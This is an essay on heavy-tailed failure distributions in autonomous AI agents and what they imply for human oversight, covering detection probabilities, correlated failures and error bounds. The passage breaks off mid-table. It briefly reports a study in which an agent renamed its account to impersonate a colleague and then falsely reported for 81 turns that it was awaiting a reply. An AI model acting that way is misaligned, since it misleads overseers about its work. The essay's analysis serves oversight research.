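# Heavy-tailed failures in autonomous AI systems and what they require of oversight

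## What a failure distribution is, and when it is heavy-tailed

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result, often over many steps. Its failure distribution gives the probability that it fails zero times, once, twice and so on over a given stretch of operation, such as a week or a thousand tasks. Anyone deciding whether an agent may run without supervision needs to know the average number of failures and also how quickly the probabilities shrink as the number of failures grows, because two agents with the same average can differ enormously in their worst week. When the probabilities of large numbers of failures shrink unusually slowly, the distribution is heavy-tailed.

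### Faults, failures and severity

The terms "failure" and "fault" come from dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a departure from correct service a failure and its underlying cause a fault, which may lie dormant until some input activates it. For an agent, a failure is one action or output that breaks the system's requirements, whether or not anybody notices. If a refund agent misreads one clause of a returns policy, the misreading is the fault and each wrong refund that follows is a failure. If it issues 500 wrong refunds, the failure count N is 500.

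Failures that share a cause or trigger one another form a cluster. If many copies of an agent run on the same model, prompt or tool, a defect in it can make them all fail together. Severity is how much harm a single failure or cluster does. Avižienis and colleagues grade it by comparing the harm with the benefit of correct service. The two are about equal in a minor failure, while the harm is orders of magnitude greater in a catastrophic one.

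They count failures differently from the method above. They define a failure as the switch from correct to incorrect service and treat everything until the repair as a single outage, so 500 wrong refunds in a row would be one failure with a long outage. This definition suits an agent less well than a server that is down, because each further action the agent takes may move money or delete a file.

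The number of failures in a run can be a poor guide to their severity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything in the outside world. Counting every useless report as a failure gives a total above 80, while counting only outside changes gives two. Either method is defensible, but a failure rate means little unless its author states which was used.

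### Mean, variance and the Poisson benchmark

Here are ten weeks of invented failure counts for two systems.

| System | Failures in each week | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3, 0, 4, 2, 1, 3, 4, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 18, 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 28.6 | 14.3 |

The mean, E[N], is the total divided by the number of weeks. The variance, E[(N − E[N])²], is the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring gives a single bad week great weight. System B's squared distances sum to 286, and the week with 18 failures contributes 256 of that. The tail probability, P(N > n), is the chance that the count exceeds n. If the operator can clean up after at most ten failures a week, the tail probability at ten is the most relevant measure. System B exceeded ten failures in one of its ten weeks and system A never did, a difference that the mean does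 not show.

How much variation should one expect from bad luck alone? If failures occur independently of one another, at a constant average of λ per week, the count follows the Poisson distribution:

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The mean and variance of a Poisson distribution both equal λ, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 1. A ratio clearly above 1 indicates overdispersion, meaning more variation than independent failures at a constant rate would give. With λ = 2, a week of 18 or more failures has a probability of about six in a trillion, so bad luck does not explain system B's seventh week.

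A simple formal version of the test multiplies the ratio by the number of weeks, which gives 10 for system A and 143 for system B. For Poisson counts over ten weeks, this figure approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom and exceeds 17 about one time in twenty. The approximation is rough when the mean is as low as two, but 143 is too far above 17 for that to matter.

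Ordinary computers fail this kind of test too. Schroeder and Gibson's *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems* analysed some 23,000 failures logged by administrators at Los Alamos National Laboratory over nine years. In one large system, the three machines that also did visualization were 6% of the total but had 20% of the failures. Even among the machines that did only computation, failure counts varied more than they would under a Poisson distribution. This evidence is old and concerns hardware and conventional software, so it gives no numbers for agents. But it suggests that the assumption that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate needs checking even for familiar machinery.

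Overdispersion does not establish a heavy tail, though, because uneven failure rates are enough to push the variance-to-mean ratio above 1. The geometric distribution with mean 2, for instance, has a ratio of 3, but it is not heavy-tailed because its tail shrinks exponentially. The chance of 18 or more failures is (2/3)^18, or about 1 in 1,500, which is vastly more than the Poisson figure.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

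A distribution is heavy-tailed when P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. X can be a failure count or an amount of harm. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, have a finite mean and variance. Schroeder and Gibson found that the lognormal fits repair times well.

Power laws can be much wilder. In a power law, P(X > x) shrinks roughly in proportion to x^(−α), and the exponent α is the tail index. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write in a form equivalent to

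P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for x ≥ θ,

where θ is the smallest possible value. The average of X^n is infinite exactly when α is at most n. So the mean is infinite if α is at most 1, and the variance is infinite if α is at most 2. Where they are finite, the mean is αθ/(α − 1) and the variance is αθ²/((α − 1)²(α − 2)). With θ = 1, the three cases come out as follows.

| Tail index α | Mean | Variance | P(X > 10) | P(X > 100) |
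|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | about 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 40 |

At α = 3, the average over a long record converges, and the usual error bars around it are roughly right. At α = 1.5, the average still converges, but slowly and with sudden jumps, and the usual error bars are not valid because they assume a finite variance. One draw in a thousand at this α is more than 33 times the mean.

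At α = 0.8 the mean is infinite, even though every single value is finite. Values up to M contribute 4(M^0.2 − 1) to the mean, which is about 6 for M = 100, about 21 for M = 10,000 and about 59 for M = 1,000,000. This contribution grows without limit as M increases, so the average of a sample never settles as more values are added.

A simple calculation can produce an infinite mean. Chen and Wang point out that if U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. A fault that repeats until somebody notices it, with a chance of detection that is sometimes close to zero, has much the same structure. They also collect tail indices from real losses, which range from 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business and from 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. Financial returns have lighter tails, typically with a finite mean and infinite moments only from the fourth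 or fifth upwards. These figures make infinite variance a hypothesis worth taking seriously for AI agents, but they can't be used to estimate α for a particular agent, because none of them concerns AI agents and the banking and cyber figures measure money rather than numbers of failures.

A system can also have heavy-tailed losses even if it is better than its predecessor nearly all the time. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes modelling an AI component as a mixture of ordinary behaviour and, with a small probability ε, a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the old process lost 1 unit per task. The new one loses 0.8 in 999 tasks out of 1,000, and in the remaining task its loss follows a Pareto distribution with θ = 10 and α = 1.5, whose mean is 30. The average loss falls by 17%, to about 0.83, but the variance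 is now infinite. Perrier would set ε and the heaviness of the tail by expert judgement until data arrive, so the model describes what could happen and is not based on measurements.

### Three things people call a long tail

People use "long tail" for at least three different things, and arguments about AI reliability often slide between them.

A single fault can cause a large number of failures, like the refund agent's 500 wrong payments. Here the failure count N has the heavy tail, and each failure may be trivial. Even when N is 1, the failure can be extremely severe, such as the deletion of a production database or a disclosure of medical records. The total harm of a cluster is the sum of the severities of its N failures. If counts and severities are independent and both have finite means, the tail of that sum is about as heavy as the heavier of the count and severity tails.

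The remaining sense is a great many rare kinds of failure. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah et al., 2026) sorts 385 real faults in agentic systems into 34 types, and the list may not be complete. But variety alone does not produce large clusters of failures. If 1,000 different rare faults each have an independent 1-in-500 chance of causing one failure in a given week, the weekly count is almost exactly Poisson with mean 2, like system A's. Testing tends to miss rare kinds of failure, but that is a different problem from a fault, perhaps of a familiar kind, that nobody stops.

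### The objection that every loss has a ceiling

Real losses have an upper limit. A refund agent cannot pay out more than the company has in the bank, and Chen and Wang open with the same point about finance, that the total amount of money in the world is finite. Any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean, variance and higher moments, as *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) emphasizes, so it is a mistake to take an infinite mean literally.

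It is less clear that a ceiling helps. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and θ = 1, and any value above a ceiling H counts as H. With H at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, the mean is 2.80, 2.98 and 3.00, while the variance is 29, 388 and 3,988. The variance is finite, as the objection requires, but its size depends almost entirely on a ceiling that may lie far beyond any failure yet observed. Taleb and Cirillo describe this problem, in which the data reach only to some level well below H, and the bounded and unbounded curves are practically indistinguishable up to that level. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same reasoning to pandemics, where the ceiling is the world's population.

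Taleb and Cirillo would fit the tail as though it had no limit and then use H to convert the result into a finite "shadow mean". Chen and Wang, however, caution that bounding the model or thinning its tail can give varying or even misleading results. I don't think a decision about oversight requires choosing between these views.

 

Infinite variance is a model of failure sizes between those people have seen and the ceiling. The important question is whether the ceiling lies above the absorbable loss, which is the largest cluster or harm that the operator and the people affected can undo or survive. Suppose that the absorbable loss is 500 failures and that cluster sizes follow the same Pareto distribution. The chance that a given cluster exceeds 500 is 500^(−1.5), or about 1 in 11,000, whether the ceiling is 10,000, a million or absent. If the ceiling is 400, the chance is zero. The objection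 therefore holds for an agent that can touch only 400 records, but not for one that can touch 10,000. One of Taleb and Cirillo's examples of a ceiling is a firm's capitalization, which its losses cannot exceed, but losses that large would bankrupt the firm.

### What "unsupervised" means

An agent runs unsupervised when no person or independent check can stop or undo its actions before harm accumulates. Someone who only reads its logs at the end of the week may be too late to do either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar standard for meaningful oversight, requiring that people be able to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing outputs alone is a weak substitute because it does not reliably catch agents' errors.

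Supervision varies in degree, and official descriptions can overstate how much there is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight failure" for cases in which harmful outcomes get through even though a supervisor is nominally responsible for catching them. One reason is that having too much to review causes fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes.

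A problem can also be noticed without being stopped. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed agent runs and found that something flagged a deviation in 31% of them, but no response in any run removed the deviation. A language model did the annotation, and because the sample contains only failures, the result cannot show how often a flag rescues a run.

The degree of supervision therefore depends on how many actions the agent takes between checks, how likely a check is to notice a fault, and whether the checker can stop the agent and undo its actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and is checked hourly, up to 1,000 failures can occur between checks, even if the checks catch every fault. That may be ample supervision for an agent that labels photographs, where the operator can redo 5,000 labels overnight. If the same agent also sends payments, and the company can recover only 50 of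 them, the agent is unsupervised when it sends payments.

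## Why a finite average number of failures does not make a system safe to leave alone

Suppose a refund agent has a fault that produces wrong refunds until somebody notices one and the operator stops it. Each wrong refund has the same chance of being noticed, called the detection probability, q, but q usually differs between faults. A refund sent to a closed account bounces the same day, while a refund that is 2% too large may never draw a complaint. If q varies enough, a few faults can cause thousands of failures each even though the average number of failures per fault is small.

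### The repeated-fault model

A fault causes more than n failures only if nobody notices any of the first n. For a fault with a given q, therefore,

P(N > n | q) = (1 − q)^n,

and the average number of failures is 1/q. A fault with q = 1/2 averages two failures, and one with q = 1/1,000 averages a thousand.

Now suppose q varies from fault to fault, with density 1.5√q between 0 and 1. This density is invented for illustration, but it isn't pessimistic. The average q is 0.6, so people catch 60% of faults at the first failure. The chance that q is below x is x^1.5, so only about 3 faults in 100,000 have a q below 1/1,000.

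Averaging 1/q over this density gives the mean:

E[N] = ∫₀¹ (1/q) · 1.5√q dq = 1.5 ∫₀¹ q^(−1/2) dq = 3.

The variance depends on the average of N², which is (2 − q)/q² for a given q. Multiplied by the density, this behaves like 3q^(−3/2) near q = 0, so its integral diverges and the variance is infinite, even though the mean is 3.

The tail comes from averaging (1 − q)^n in the same way:

P(N > n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n · 1.5√q dq ≈ 1.33 n^(−1.5).

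A fault usually survives n failures unnoticed if its q is well below 1/n, and usually doesn't if its q is well above. The probability that it survives unnoticed is therefore roughly the chance that q is below 1/n, which is n^(−1.5). The exact integral adds a factor of 1.33, and 1.33n^(−1.5) is within 2% of the exact value from n = 100 upwards. In the terms of the previous section, the tail index is 1.5.

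The tail index depends only on the density of q near zero. If every value of q were equally likely, the mean would be infinite, as in Chen and Wang's example of 1/U. If the density were 3q², the tail index would be 3 and the variance finite. So the tail depends on how common the nearly invisible faults are, which are the faults an operator knows least about.

The longer a fault has gone unnoticed, the longer it is likely to continue. After n unnoticed failures, the expected number of further failures is 2n + 3. That is 3 for a new fault, but about 2,000 for one that has already caused 1,000 unnoticed failures, because going unnoticed for so long is evidence that q, the chance of noticing each failure, is tiny.

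### The same average with steady detection

A steady system, in which q is 1/3 for every fault, also averages 3 failures per fault, but its variance is only 6 and its tail is (2/3)^n, which shrinks exponentially. If this system and the uneven one each have 100,000 faults a year, the expected number of failures is 300,000 a year for each.

| Failures from one fault | Uneven system: expected faults a year | Steady system: expected faults a year |
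|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 40,000 | 66,700 |
| More than 5 | 8,500 | 13,200 |
| More than 10 | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| More than 100 | 130 | less than one in a trillion |
| More than 1,000 | 4.2 | practically none |
| More than 10,000 | 0.13 | practically none |

In a typical year, the largest cluster has about 3,300 failures in the uneven system and about 30 in the steady one. Roughly one year in eight, the uneven system produces a cluster of more than 10,000. It still looks better in everyday use, because its median fault causes one failure, compared with two for the steady system, and fewer of its faults cause more than any given number of failures, up to seven.

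Lowering the average number of failures can leave the risk of large clusters unchanged. Suppose the developer of the uneven system eliminates every fault whose failures people notice at least one time in ten. That removes 97% of the faults and cuts the annual total from 300,000 failures to about 95,000. The expected number of clusters of more than 1,000 failures is still 4.2, because faults that people notice so easily almost never cause that many.

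### How slowly the average settles

The error in an average over k faults shrinks as k^(−1/2) when the variance is finite, but only as k^(−(α−1)/α) when the tail index α lies between 1 and 2. For the uneven system, that rate is k^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four, and cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as much instead of a hundred.

Chandak, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation*, prove an upper bound of this form for procedures that adjust an estimate slightly after each noisy observation, as a running average does. If the noise has infinite variance but a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, the expected error falls at least as fast as k^(−(p−1)/p). In the uneven system, p can be anything below 1.5, so (p−1)/p can be arbitrarily close to 1/3. The error could fall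 faster than this bound requires, but for a plain average of power-law counts, k^(−1/3) is the actual rate by the classical limit theorem.

They also find that persistent correlation makes averages converge more slowly, even when the variance is finite. If the correlation between observations h steps apart falls only as h^(−1/2), their bound on the typical error of an average over k observations falls as k^(−1/4).

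The errors are also lopsided. For α = 1.5, about two in three long records show an average below the true mean, because they lack the large clusters that would raise it. A pilot that finds 1,000 faults has about a 4% chance of including a cluster of more than 1,000 failures. Such a cluster averages 3,000 failures, as many as the whole pilot would be expected to produce.

The slowdown is manageable at α = 1.5, where the average of 100,000 recorded faults would usually be within a few per cent of 3. The slowdown gets much worse as α approaches 1, and at α = 1.1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

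### A bad year usually comes from one fault

With a heavy tail, a very large total is nearly always the work of one very large term. For k independent faults and a large threshold x,

P(N₁ + … + N_k > x) ≈ P(largest N > x) ≈ k · P(N > x).

According to the principle of a single big jump, a sum most likely becomes large because one of its terms does. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) says there is no consensus on the principle's exact definition, but every version shares this idea. *Laplace's first law of errors applied to diffusive motion* (2024) contrasts the principle with the central limit theorem, which describes ordinary fluctuations in a sum of many terms. The single-big-jump formula requires a large threshold but works even for two terms.

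Suppose two faults have together caused exactly 1,000 failures. In the steady system, every split between them is equally likely, so there is an 80% chance that each caused at least 100. In the uneven system, that chance is about 0.2%, and one fault almost certainly caused all but a handful of the failures.

For a yearly total, the threshold for N is the excess over the expected 300,000. The chance that the uneven system exceeds its expected total by 30,000, or 10%, is about 100,000 × P(N > 30,000), which is 2.6%. In the steady system the same excess is almost 39 standard deviations, so it will not happen. After such a year, an operator of the uneven system should look for one fault that nobody caught, and should not expect to find that the system had been getting gradually worse beforehand.

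These formulas are exact only in the limit of large x, but *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) numerically compares sums of power-law variables with their largest term and finds the estimate reliable even fairly close to the peak of the distribution. It also addresses a physical version of the objection that every loss has a ceiling. A particle that can jump any distance has an infinite mean square displacement, which is hardly realistic. Giving the particle a finite speed makes the mean square displacement finite, but a version of the single-big-jump principle still holds. An agent can likewise produce only so many failures an hour, but this limit alone does not spread a bad total evenly over many faults.

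### Harm that grows faster than the number of failures

Suppose the operator discovers a cluster of N wrong refunds all at once, and one employee corrects them at a rate of one an hour. The first customer waits one hour, the second waits two, and the last waits N. Together they wait N(N + 1)/2 hours. A cluster of 10 causes 55 customer-hours of waiting and a cluster of 1,000 causes 500,500, so a cluster a hundred times larger does about nine thousand times the harm.

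In the uneven system, the mean number of failures, N, is 3, but if harm is proportional to N², the expected harm is infinite. Because the tail index is 1.5, the expected harm is infinite even if harm grows only as N^1.5.

Capping cluster size makes the expected harm finite, but its size then depends largely on the cap, as the variance of capped losses did in the previous section. If any cluster above 10,000 counts as 10,000, the average of N² is about 520. With a cap of a million, the average is about 5,300. In the steady system, the average is 15 with either cap.

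Harm doesn't always accelerate like this. If one script can reverse all 1,000 refunds at once, the thousandth adds almost nothing to the harm done by the first, and the argument fails. The argument depends on whether the capacity for repair grows with the size of the cluster.

### Pooling many deployments

When failures are heavy-tailed, good and bad luck cancel out less than usual across the many copies of an agent that a company runs or the many operators that an insurer covers. Pooling 1,000 independent deployments normally shrinks the typical fluctuation in the average by a factor of about 32, but with a tail index of 1.5 it shrinks by a factor of only 10.

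Pooling helps even less against extreme results. By the single-big-jump formula, the chance that the average over k deployments exceeds its mean by a large amount x is about k · P(N > kx), which is proportional to k^(1−α). At α = 1.5, pooling 100 deployments instead of one makes such an excess only ten times less likely. With a light tail, the chance would fall exponentially with k. If α is below 1, the exponent is positive, so pooling makes a large average loss more likely.

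The deployments need not be alike. A lemma in *The principle of a single big jump* covers sums of independent terms whose tails are different multiples of one heavy tail, where the multiple is zero for any term with a lighter tail. The tail of the sum is that heavy tail times the sum of the multiples. If 99 deployments have light tails and one has a heavy tail, the pool has the same tail as that one deployment.

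All of this assumes that failures are independent. Copies of an agent that share a model or a tool can fail together, and pooling then helps even less.

### Three grades of guarantee

A developer who promises a low average number of failures has promised something weak. If N is never negative and its mean is m, Markov's inequality gives

P(N ≥ n) ≤ m/n.

The mean alone gives no stronger bound of this type, because N could be 0 most of the time and exactly n otherwise. If faults cause an average of m = 3 failures each and there are 100,000 faults a year, the inequality allows up to 300 clusters of 1,000 or more failures a year.

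A bound on the variance is better. If it is σ², Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(N ≥ m + t) ≤ σ²/t².

Chebyshev's bound falls with the square of the distance from the mean, but a developer who promises a finite variance without giving a figure has promised very little. With a ceiling of one million failures, the uneven system has a finite variance of about 5,300. Chebyshev's inequality then allows 533 clusters of 1,000 or more failures, a weaker limit than the 300 from Markov's inequality.

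Best of all is a hard bound, under which N never exceeds some number B.

| Guarantee for each fault | Clusters of 1,000 or more allowed per 100,000 faults | Clusters of 10,000 or more allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 3 | 300 | 30 |
| Mean of 3 and variance of 6 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Never more than 500 failures | 0 | 0 |

The theory of prediction contains examples of all these strengths except a plain variance bound. Solomonoff prediction is an idealized method, impossible to compute exactly, that considers every computable explanation of a sequence and gives simpler explanations more weight. The complexity K of a source is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares the method with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor expects E errors, Solomonoff prediction expects fewer than

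E + H + √(2EH),

where H is at most about 0.69K plus a constant. With E = 100 and K = 1,000, and ignoring the constant, that is about 1,170 errors. For a random source this is a guarantee about the mean only, and the theorem contains nothing on the variance or the tail. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 1.17 million errors could be as high as one in a thousand.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that, because the theory bounds total loss only in expectation, future loss is small for most observed histories but not for all of them.

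If the sequence has no randomness, the guarantee becomes a hard bound. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the total number of errors is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of any program that generates the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, that means at most about 1,400 errors, however long the sequence runs. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains that errors are limited because each one at least halves the probability that the predictor had assigned to the sequence so far. A true program of K bits keeps that probability above roughly 2^(−K), so it can't be halved much more than K times.

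The halving argument does not work for agents that choose actions as well as make predictions. For them, the same work proves only a limit of about 2^K errors, because each error may rule out just one wrong program. With K = 20, the limit rises from about 20 to about a million. The work conjectures that a limit proportional to K exists, but describes its arguments for this as weak.

Even a hard bound can be too loose to help. Chernov and colleagues imagine a predictor that is repeatedly shown the same complicated 512-by-512-pixel image. The standard bound allows millions of errors, although any sensible predictor would predict the same image after a few repetitions. Their bound takes account of earlier observations and reduces the total to a small constant.

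There is also useful ground between a bound on the mean and a hard bound. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, study a predictor that averages over a list of candidate models, one of which is true. Write δ for the accepted chance that the bound fails, and w for the initial weight on the true model. Markov's inequality limits the cumulative error to (1/δ) · ln(1/w), while they prove a limit of

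e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)).

With ln(1/w) = 10 and δ at one in a million, Markov's limit is 10 million and the paper's is about 1,040. Neither figure is a count of failures, because the paper's error measures the distance between predicted and true probabilities. The comparison still shows that a weak guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a heavy tail, since sometimes a stronger result holds but nobody has proved it yet.

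*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives a hard bound for generation, which is closer to what language models do. The generator must produce new valid items from an unknown language, where a language is an infinite set of items. At each step it outputs an item and then sees a new valid example. Its algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate language and outputs the item for which the languages containing it have the highest total weight. After seeing the example, the algorithm sets the weight of every candidate that doesn't contain the example to zero, and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that doesn't contain the item it output.

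The total weight never rises, but the true language's weight doubles with every mistake. With a million candidates, each starting at weight 1, the true language's weight can double at most 19 times without exceeding the total, so the generator makes at most 19 mistakes on any valid stream of examples. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee fewer for every class of that size. For an infinite list of candidates, they prove a limit on mistakes that grows with the logarithm of the true language's position in the list. At position one million, the limit is about 60.

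A limit on the number of mistakes barely constrains when they happen. Kleinberg and colleagues describe two languages that share many items. The generator can be right until it has used up every shared item and then make its only mistake. For infinite lists of languages, they prove that an algorithm with the best known guarantee on when it makes its last mistake must sometimes make a number of mistakes proportional to the language's position in the list, rather than to the logarithm of that position.

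An agent developer can't apply these results directly, because they assume that the truth is among the candidates and that correct data keep arriving. A Solomonoff predictor receives the real next symbol after every guess, and the generator receives a new valid example after every output. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their results to noisy examples, with limits that grow with the noise. In the repeated-fault model, by contrast, wrong refunds accumulate because nothing reveals that they are wrong. The bounds also count all mistakes equally, so one of 19 mistakes could be deleting a database.

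### When the average is enough

None of this counts against an agent if each of its failures does the same small amount of harm, h. Its expected harm is then h · E[N], whatever the tail looks like and however the failures depend on one another. In that case, avoiding large clusters for their own sake can increase the total harm. Suppose the uneven system averages 3 failures per fault and the alternative, a process with steady detection, averages 4. At 100,000 faults a year, the uneven system causes 300,000 failures, about 12,600 of them in clusters of more than 1,000, while the steady process causes 400,000. An operator who chooses the steady process to avoid those clusters ends up with 100,000 more failures a year.

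The essay *low stakes alignment* describes a setting in which this reasoning is sound. Stakes are low if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, L is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect and T is the total number of decisions, the goal is to lose at most a constant times ρL√T compared with a system that behaves as intended. The essay derives this bound from a theorem about convex losses and gives only a heuristic argument that something similar should hold for neural networks.

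As a fraction of the maximum possible loss, ρT, this amount is L/√T, ignoring a constant factor. With a million decisions, that fraction is 1% if retraining takes effect after 10 decisions and 100% if it takes effect after 1,000. The repeated-fault model violates the condition even when ρ is tiny, because a fault goes uncorrected until somebody notices it, so the delay has no fixed limit. The essay also acknowledges that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes if people can't understand what AI systems are doing.

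The average number of failures can show that a system is safe to leave alone only if harm is proportional to the number of failures, and the operator and the people affected can absorb any cluster that can occur. Proportional harm is plausible when each failure affects a different person slightly and repair capacity keeps up. A retailer with large reserves may easily absorb 10,000 wrong refunds of $5 each, since $50,000 is small beside the $1.5 million it already expects to lose in a year, but the same cluster could put a small shop out of business.

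The operator must also know the true mean, which is hard to estimate. If one fault in every 100,000 in the uneven system had only a one-in-a-million chance of being noticed each time it caused a failure, that fault would cause a million failures on average and raise the mean from 3 to 13. A record of 10,000 faults would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a fault. The operator can know the mean only if something rules out these faults, such as a cap on the agent's actions or an audit that is certain to find them, or if the record is long enough to include many of them and the agent and its work stayed the same throughout.

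## What makes the failures of AI agents cluster

In the repeated-fault model, large clusters come only from a fault that nobody notices for a long time. Failures can also cluster because copies of an agent share a defect, one failure sets off others, an agent builds on its own early mistake, agents imitate one another, or a system under strain tips into a different state. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The size of the worst clusters depends on the mechanism, and the failure log often contains signs of which one is at work.

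### Copies with a common cause

Suppose a company runs n copies of an agent, and each copy fails on a given day with probability p. If the copies fail independently, the number of failures has variance np(1 − p). If every two copies have correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), so

Var(N) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 copies and p = 0.01, the mean is 10 failures a day whatever ρ is. The standard deviation is about 3 when ρ = 0 and about 32 when ρ = 0.1. A modest correlation has this large an effect because 1,000 copies form nearly a million ordered pairs. Adding more copies doesn't help, since at ρ = 0.1 the standard deviation of the share that fails never drops below about 3 percentage points.

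The formula gives the variance but not the shape of the tail, so an operator who knows p and ρ exactly still doesn't know how bad the worst day will be. Suppose that on one day in ten all 1,000 copies share a single draw, so that either all of them fail or none does, and that on other days they are independent. Then ρ = 0.1, and all the copies fail on one day in 1,000. If p instead varies from day to day, following a beta distribution with mean 0.01 and the same ρ, more than half the copies fail on only about one day in 20,000.

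The closest estimates of ρ come from running one agent many times on the same question. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) did this up to 64 times per question and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in correctness that comes from differences between questions. This is also the correlation between two runs on the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that need reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents.

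In the example above, the GAIA correlations would give a standard deviation of about 55 to 88 failures. That probably overstates the danger for most fleets, because it assumes all 1,000 copies face the same question on the same day. The GAIA agents also failed far more than 1% of the time, and the correlation could differ at low failure rates. On the hardest GAIA questions, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised accuracy from 6.6% to 44.2% and the correlation from 0.30 to 0.63, so copies of a more capable agent may fail less often but be more likely to fail together.

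Copies of an agent can still perform very differently. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 18,000 runs across four scientific tasks. About 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration. The rest came from changing the configuration, which includes the model, the time limit and the information given to the agent. Copies in a fleet usually share all of these.

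Using different models may not remove the common cause, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after the analysis controlled for company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among the models that got a question wrong. In its test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

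Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options attract many models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much two models agree beyond what would be expected from their error rates and from how strongly each question's wrong options attract other models. On a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 is the maximum, this excess averaged about 0.14 across 38 models and ten benchmarks. It fell from 0.167 for pairs whose writing had the most structure in common, as measured by compressing their responses together, to 0.086 for pairs with the least. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore remove about half of the excess, though the study shows an association and not the effect of swapping models. Total agreement, including the expected part, also matters to an operator, because a wrong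 option that attracts every model is itself a common cause of failure.

High confidence does not rule out shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models and found that when two models gave the same wrong answer, both were highly confident in it. The comparison rests on only 12 shared wrong answers, and the excess agreement was not statistically significant. All of these comparisons between models used questions with fixed answers, and agents that can go wrong in thousands of ways may make the same mistakes less often.

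In the repeated-fault model, spreading a fault over 1,000 copies makes the cluster build up 1,000 times faster but no larger, because each failure still has its own chance of alerting somebody. If detection happens on a schedule instead, as with a nightly review, 1,000 copies produce 1,000 times as many failures before anybody looks.

One sign of a common cause is that many copies fail in the same way at about the same time, often just after a change to the model, the prompt or a tool, while copies on the old version keep working normally. Another is that doubling the fleet doubles the standard deviation of the daily number of failures, which would rise by only about 40% if failures were independent.

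### Failures that set off other failures

One agent's wrong output can become another agent's input. Suppose each failure directly sets off a random number of further failures, with a Poisson distribution and an average of m, the spread factor. Mathematicians call this a branching process. The first failure sets off m others on average, those set off m² and so on, so for m below 1 the mean size of the cluster, counting the first failure, is

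1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

To find the variance V, treat each failure that the first one sets off as the start of its own cluster. The m expected clusters contribute mV, and the randomness in their number contributes m/(1 − m)². Solving V = mV + m/(1 − m)² gives

V = m/(1 − m)³.

| Spread factor m | Mean cluster | Variance | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | practically none |
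| 0.9 | 10 | 900 | about 1 in 100,000 |
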